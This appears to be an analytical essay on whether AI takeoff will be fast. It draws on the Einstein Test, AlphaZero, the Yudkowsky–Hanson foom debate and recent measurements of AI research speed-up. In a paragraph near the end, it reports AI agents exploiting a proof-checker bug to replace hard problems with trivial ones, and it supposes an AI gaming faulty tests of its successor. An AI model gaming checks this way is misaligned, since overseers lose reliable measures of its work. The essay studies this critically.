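Even a complete set of physical laws would leave much of the world undetermined. The laws describe how one state leads to the next, but not which state the world is in. They don't determine that dogs exist, which proteins a particular virus uses, or who owns a chip factory. A human genome has about three billion letters, each worth up to two bits, so it can hold up to about six billion bits. A kilobyte of physical law contains almost none of this information, because the genome is largely the result of historical accidents.

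Some facts do follow from the laws of physics plus a known starting point, such as how a given molecule behaves in water. Computing them exactly is usually impossible. In quantum physics, fully describing 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a typical protein has thousands of atoms. Chemists use approximations that need far less computation, but they have to check the approximations against measurements.

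Advocates of a fast takeoff can reply that people have already recorded a vast number of such facts. An AI with access to genome databases and the medical literature doesn't have to rediscover them, and it may notice connections that researchers have missed. This is a strong reply, but it changes the argument. The superintelligence with a webcam is impressive because it starts with almost nothing, while one that has read the scientific literature starts with the results of centuries of observation. The important question is then how often the next fact it needs is missing from the record.

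### Training a machine on the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test relevant to this question: whether a system that learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis calls this the Einstein Test and considers it a way to assess human-level AI. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes another version, in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system must produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had already used the name in *The Einstein Test*, which proposed rediscovery as a test of superintelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title.

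The 1911 test has a great advantage over the falling apple because its data is known to be sufficient, so if a capable system failed, the fault would lie in its reasoning. Einstein finished general relativity with very little evidence that was not available in 1911. The record already included special relativity, the unexplained drift of Mercury's orbit, the mathematics of curved spaces, and a 1911 paper in which Einstein predicted that gravity bends light, though by only half the correct amount.

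For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about learning from a few frames of video. The system would start with a library of human observations and many hints. Success would show that a machine can make a major theoretical advance without new experiments, but not that it could do so without data from earlier ones.

Even with this library, several theories would fit. In 1912 and 1913 Gunnar Nordström developed theories of gravity that were compatible with special relativity but predicted no bending of light. A good answer would include both Nordström's approach and Einstein's, use Mercury's orbit to choose between them, and recommend observing stars during an eclipse. The examiners should also count how many wrong theories the system proposes, since a long enough list would contain the right one by chance.

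A few groups have trained models on historical text, though none of the models is known to have derived relativity. *GPT-1905* describes a model of the same name with 3.29 billion weights, trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1905. It suits the version of the test about special relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The paper cites Hassabis's question, but the model can't be used to answer it, because general relativity was already famous by 1930.

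The work of Levine and colleagues shows how hard a fair test would be. Some details of the Second World War and the United Nations reached the model despite a filter for later material, probably through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Scanned text also contains errors, and a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. To make the model follow instructions, the researchers also used a modern language model as a judge, which could pass on modern ideas.

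Both projects used mainly English text, although Einstein and most of the physicists he drew on published in German. Old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If such a model failed to find general relativity, it would probably be because the model was too weak. Extra training on mathematics, using problems it generates itself as Minimo does, might make it stronger without exposing it to any later physics.

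However, the model has solved a few simple programming problems after seeing examples in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after its training data ends. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the correct decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a small example of a model working out something that its training text could not have contained, though it is far simpler than relativity.

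Researchers could test the falling-apple claim more directly with invented worlds. They could generate about a million simple sets of physical laws, pick one at random, and show people and AI systems short videos of objects that obey it. Because the researchers would know all the candidates, they could calculate how many frames a perfect reasoner would need to identify the right one. Comparing that number with the number that people and AI systems need would show how inefficiently each uses its data. Yudkowsky assumes this inefficiency in his argument but does not measure it.

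## What does success in formal games say about the speed of takeoff?

In 2011 Kruel asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules. His question suggests a way to test the expectation of an intelligence explosion. If a general intelligence can raise its abilities by thought alone, it should do so first in a formal game, where the rules are complete and it needs no data. Programs have since passed much of this test, AlphaZero most clearly, but their success is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than failure would have been against one.

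Failure to master chess from its rules would be stronger evidence against the possibility of a fast takeoff than success would be for it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program has a 95 per cent chance of success if a fast takeoff is possible and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. The second figure is still high because a program may be able to master chess with methods that are of little use elsewhere. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance that a fast takeoff is possible at 61 per cent after a success and 11 per cent after a failure.

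AlphaZero also had an easier task than an AI in an intelligence explosion would have, because it only had to get better at chess, not at learning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop from human level to superintelligence, distinguishes improvements to an AI's design from improvements to its training data. AlphaZero's search produced better and better training data, but people had fixed the network's design and the learning method in advance. An AI that took off by improving itself would have to find a better learning method, use it to become a better researcher, and then find an even better method.

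### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky calls "foom". AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in October 2017.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood it, Hanson believed that AI ability depends mostly on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies, so no single project can pull far ahead. AlphaGo Zero came from a single laboratory, used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and had a simpler design than its predecessors, yet it was the strongest version so far. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than every professional,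 and none had redesigned itself.

Yudkowsky expected the reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn the same closed system. In his view, a defender of slow progress must now assume three things:

- The real world contains many "empirical bits", facts that are very hard to learn even for a mind that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days.
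- People have gathered these facts over centuries.
- An AI can't quickly take them over from people, although people learn them from one another.

Language models have made the last assumption hard to defend, except for facts that nobody has written down.

Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could outgrow everyone else across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. Computer science already has many simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that far outperform people at particular tasks, and Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most practical software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the main difficulty. He therefore expected that finding another tool, or even the last one needed, would not let its owners overtake the world.

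In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a larger step than steady progress would produce, but thought it was in line with the occasional jumps of the previous 70 years. He recalled that people in the 1960s had expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything.

Each of them has been partly right. Language models can write software, prove theorems and work out unfamiliar video games, which is much more than one would expect from a single kind of system if Hanson's argument were right. His 2019 estimate that human-level AI was probably at least a century away also looks far too long. However, much of these models' breadth comes from accumulated human knowledge, as Hanson's view would suggest. No laboratory has pulled far ahead either, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models of roughly similar strength.

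Yudkowsky also underrated human knowledge of Go when he called our accumulated skills "crap". AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences, so the human knowledge was often good. The program could do without it because the rules of Go contain enough information to work it out again. Nobody can work out the genome of a particular virus from the laws of physics alone.

### What makes a game a special case

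In the 2019 interview, Hanson suggested listing the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than other problems. The most important is probably that a program can try things out using very little computing time. Each of AlphaZero's chess training games took less than four seconds of chip time and was a complete experiment with a perfectly accurate result.

MuZero did about as well without using the rules in its search, but it too could play an enormous number of real games. In these cases, having unlimited quick trials may have mattered more than being able to reason from a specification.

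Go also has a clear score, since the rules determine who wins and nobody has to judge whether it was a good game. If a program can't reach a score to learn from, even a vast number of trials may be useless, as they were for MuZero in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The world of Go is small and closed. A few hundred numbers describe the position, and nothing outside the board can change it. A factory manager has to allow for strikes, floods and new laws, which the machines' manuals don't cover.

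### A world that contains other computers

The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), pointed out that the rules of Go also differ from the real world in containing no computers. A Go program may play against a computer, but that computer is outside the game, because the board is far too small to contain one. A program that models the real world has to include other computers in its model, and some of them may be modelling that program.

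Hotz gives the example of someone who trains a huge model on all past share prices, uses it to get rich, and spends the profits on more chips for the next model. Many hedge funds already try something like this, but most of the people who run them aren't billionaires. To predict prices, the model has to predict what all the other funds and their computers will do. Hotz argues that the strategy dominates only if its owner has more computing power than the rest of the market combined.

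He concludes that a fast takeoff is unlikely unless one system controls most of the world's computing power, or one group finds a trick that makes its AI 10²⁰ times more efficient than everyone else's. He doesn't expect anyone to find such a trick. He opposes legal limits on the size of training runs because someone who broke the limit might end up with a single dominant system.

Part of this argument has a mathematical basis. Perfect play in Go is safe against any opponent, however much computing power the opponent has, so a perfect player doesn't need to model its opponent. Equilibrium play gives no such guarantee in a market with many participants.

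Hotz sets the bar too high when he asks for more computing power than everyone else combined. A fund can profit from a small but reliable advantage without simulating its rivals in detail. Similarly, a poor Go player can beat KataGo by exploiting one blind spot. An AI could exploit such blind spots in stronger opponents, but people might also find ways to defeat a superhuman AI. The argument applies less to work that has no opponent, such as designing a better battery.

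### Which real tasks resemble a game?

Real tasks differ widely in how far they share the advantages of Go:

| Task | Are the rules known? | What does a trial cost? | Is the result clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Completely | Seconds of computing | Yes |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Completely | Usually little | Yes, but not whether the theorem matters |
| Making a program faster | Almost completely | Seconds to hours | Mostly, though tests can miss errors |
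| Training a better AI model | The code is known, but not the effect of a change | Hours to months | In part |
| Trading shares | Not how other traders will react | Real money | Yes, but luck obscures skill |
| Developing a drug | Only in part | Often years | Only after tests on patients |

Many of AI's recent successes belong near the top of this table. The successes that Genewein and colleagues list include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In each case, a computer can do most of the checking.

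A task can share all of Go's advantages and still be too hard to solve. Someone trying to break a modern cipher has its full specification and can find out in a fraction of a second whether a guess is right. Yet a well-designed cipher may resist any attacker that could ever exist, including a superintelligence.

### AI research as a test case

Arguments for a fast takeoff usually assume that AI will speed up AI research. This work is game-like in some ways. A program either runs or crashes, benchmarks give a score, and companies can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That last measure is called pretraining loss:

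loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens in the text and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing those before it. It is an average code length, like the one in Achille and Soatto's theorem, and a lower value is better.

OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

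Loss is an imperfect score, however. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Like a count of the pieces in chess, loss is a useful guide, but it doesn't settle the result as checkmate does.

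Another difference from Go is the time and resources that experiments require. Genewein and colleagues note that even artificial researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, though this constraint is weaker for experiments inside a computer than for physical ones.

A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could complete a small training experiment of 10¹⁹ operations in under six hours. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take it over 600 years, or about three weeks if 10,000 such chips shared the work. A researcher can therefore try many ideas in small experiments but few in large runs.

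Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale might well discard it. Davidson agrees that such effects count against a takeoff driven by software alone, but guesses that they slow it only a little.

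Some of the progress also comes from data collected outside the computer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The data improved partly through smarter filtering, which an AI could do by itself, and partly through collecting more of what people had written. The experiments went only up to 10¹⁹ operations, so the ratio may differ for the largest models.

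A simple formula gives an idea of how much the cost of experiments could slow a takeoff. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking and writing code, with the rest spent waiting for experiments. If an AI does the thinking s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 9.9 if f is 90 per cent, and by a factor of 2 if f is 50 per cent. The formula applies only if the AI runs the same experiments as a person would. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, which would matter more than faster thinking.

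The measured speed-up so far is large but well short of a takeoff. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

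If going from human-level to far superhuman AI took ten years at the old rate of progress, doubling that rate would cut this to five years. Cutting it to three months would require progress 40 times as fast as the old rate. The speed-up could keep growing, as proponents of a fast takeoff expect, but a single estimate can't show whether it will.

### Frictions that games avoid

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow or stop progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. Most of them hardly arise in a formal game:

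| Possible friction | In a game like Go | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Self-play makes more | Models can make their own data where they can check it |
| Money, chips and energy run short | A modest cost by today's standards | Costs rise with the size of experiments |
| Neural networks aren't enough | They were enough, together with search | Unknown |
| Research gets harder | People had already found the learning method | Each new idea may take more effort |
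| Models can't form new concepts | The program had to work out its own strategy | New concepts may need testing in the real world |
| Nobody can measure superhuman general ability | The rules determine the winner | Models outgrow benchmarks or exploit their faults |
| Society slows development on purpose | Nobody has much reason to | Governments or companies may set limits |

Genewein and colleagues leave open how serious each friction is. For example, they cite an estimate that chipmakers now need about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep improving chips at the same rate. But they estimate that the effective supply of computing power, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after roughly 15 months, though these researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

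One worry is that models trained on human writing may only recombine human ideas, without forming new concepts. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence against a strong version of this claim, because it found variations that professionals had not known. But people had already defined the objects and moves it worked with. Genewein and colleagues think a superintelligence might have to find new concepts in raw sensor data and check them against reality, which would tie its progress to the speed of physical experiments.

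AI agents have already exploited a faulty test of their work. In one study, a group of agents was working on mathematical conjectures when one of them found a bug in the automatic proof checker. The bug let the agents replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. A Go program can't win by changing the rules of Go, but an AI that designs its successor could do well on a faulty test without making the successor any better.

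Companies could also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each laboratory set limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss. One drawback, according to Lorica, is that a limit on loss wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning, so laboratories would have a reason to get more out of it.

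### Tasks without an automatic check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to check, so the results may make full automation look closer than it is.

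To test open-ended research, Kapoor's team gave an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing power to do its own research and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the system's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the system ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, overrated its own work, and left much of its time and computing power unused.

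Two papers are a small sample, the graders may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have appeared since. Some researchers think better software around the model would fix part of the problem. Still, these failures differ from those a program can learn to avoid by playing a game. A Go program that sticks to a bad plan loses and learns from the loss, but this system got no signal that its hypothesis was uninteresting.

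Formal games differ from AI research in more than how easily results can be checked. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a new training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The task has a numerical score, yet after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of that method's improvement. The test covers only one invention so far, but the result suggests that a clear score doesn't help much when each trial is expensive and few ideas lead to any improvement.

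OpenAI's own figures are also mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Many of these tasks are presumably easy to check, so the agents don't struggle only with open-ended work.

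### What each side can infer

Proponents of a fast takeoff can infer from games that human skill is not a natural limit. In fields where trials take little time and compute and results are clear, a machine can start from scratch and overtake centuries of human work within days. To conclude that takeoff will be fast, proponents must also assume that AI research resembles such a field or soon will. It could come to resemble one if an AI learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, because the AI would then have an approximate simulator of its own development that needs little compute. If the takeoff is to extend beyond software, they must also assume that the AI can gain power in the physical world without many slow experiments.

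AlphaZero and its successors had fast trials and indisputable results, so sceptics can infer that games provide almost no evidence about how fast a machine improves without them. To conclude that a takeoff will be slow, sceptics must also assume that an AI can't get around slow trials by using existing records, choosing better experiments or running many at once, and that the slow trials matter. An AI that far surpassed people only at software, mathematics and breaking into computers might already be very powerful, even if it were no better than people at developing drugs.

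Researchers could test part of this disagreement. Before running a few hundred training experiments of different sizes, they could ask an AI and a group of human experts to predict the results, then repeat this with each new generation of models. If the AI's predictions of the large experiments quickly became accurate, it could skip many of them, and AI research would be becoming more like a game. The need to run experiments would continue to limit the benefit of faster thinking if the predictions stayed poor.
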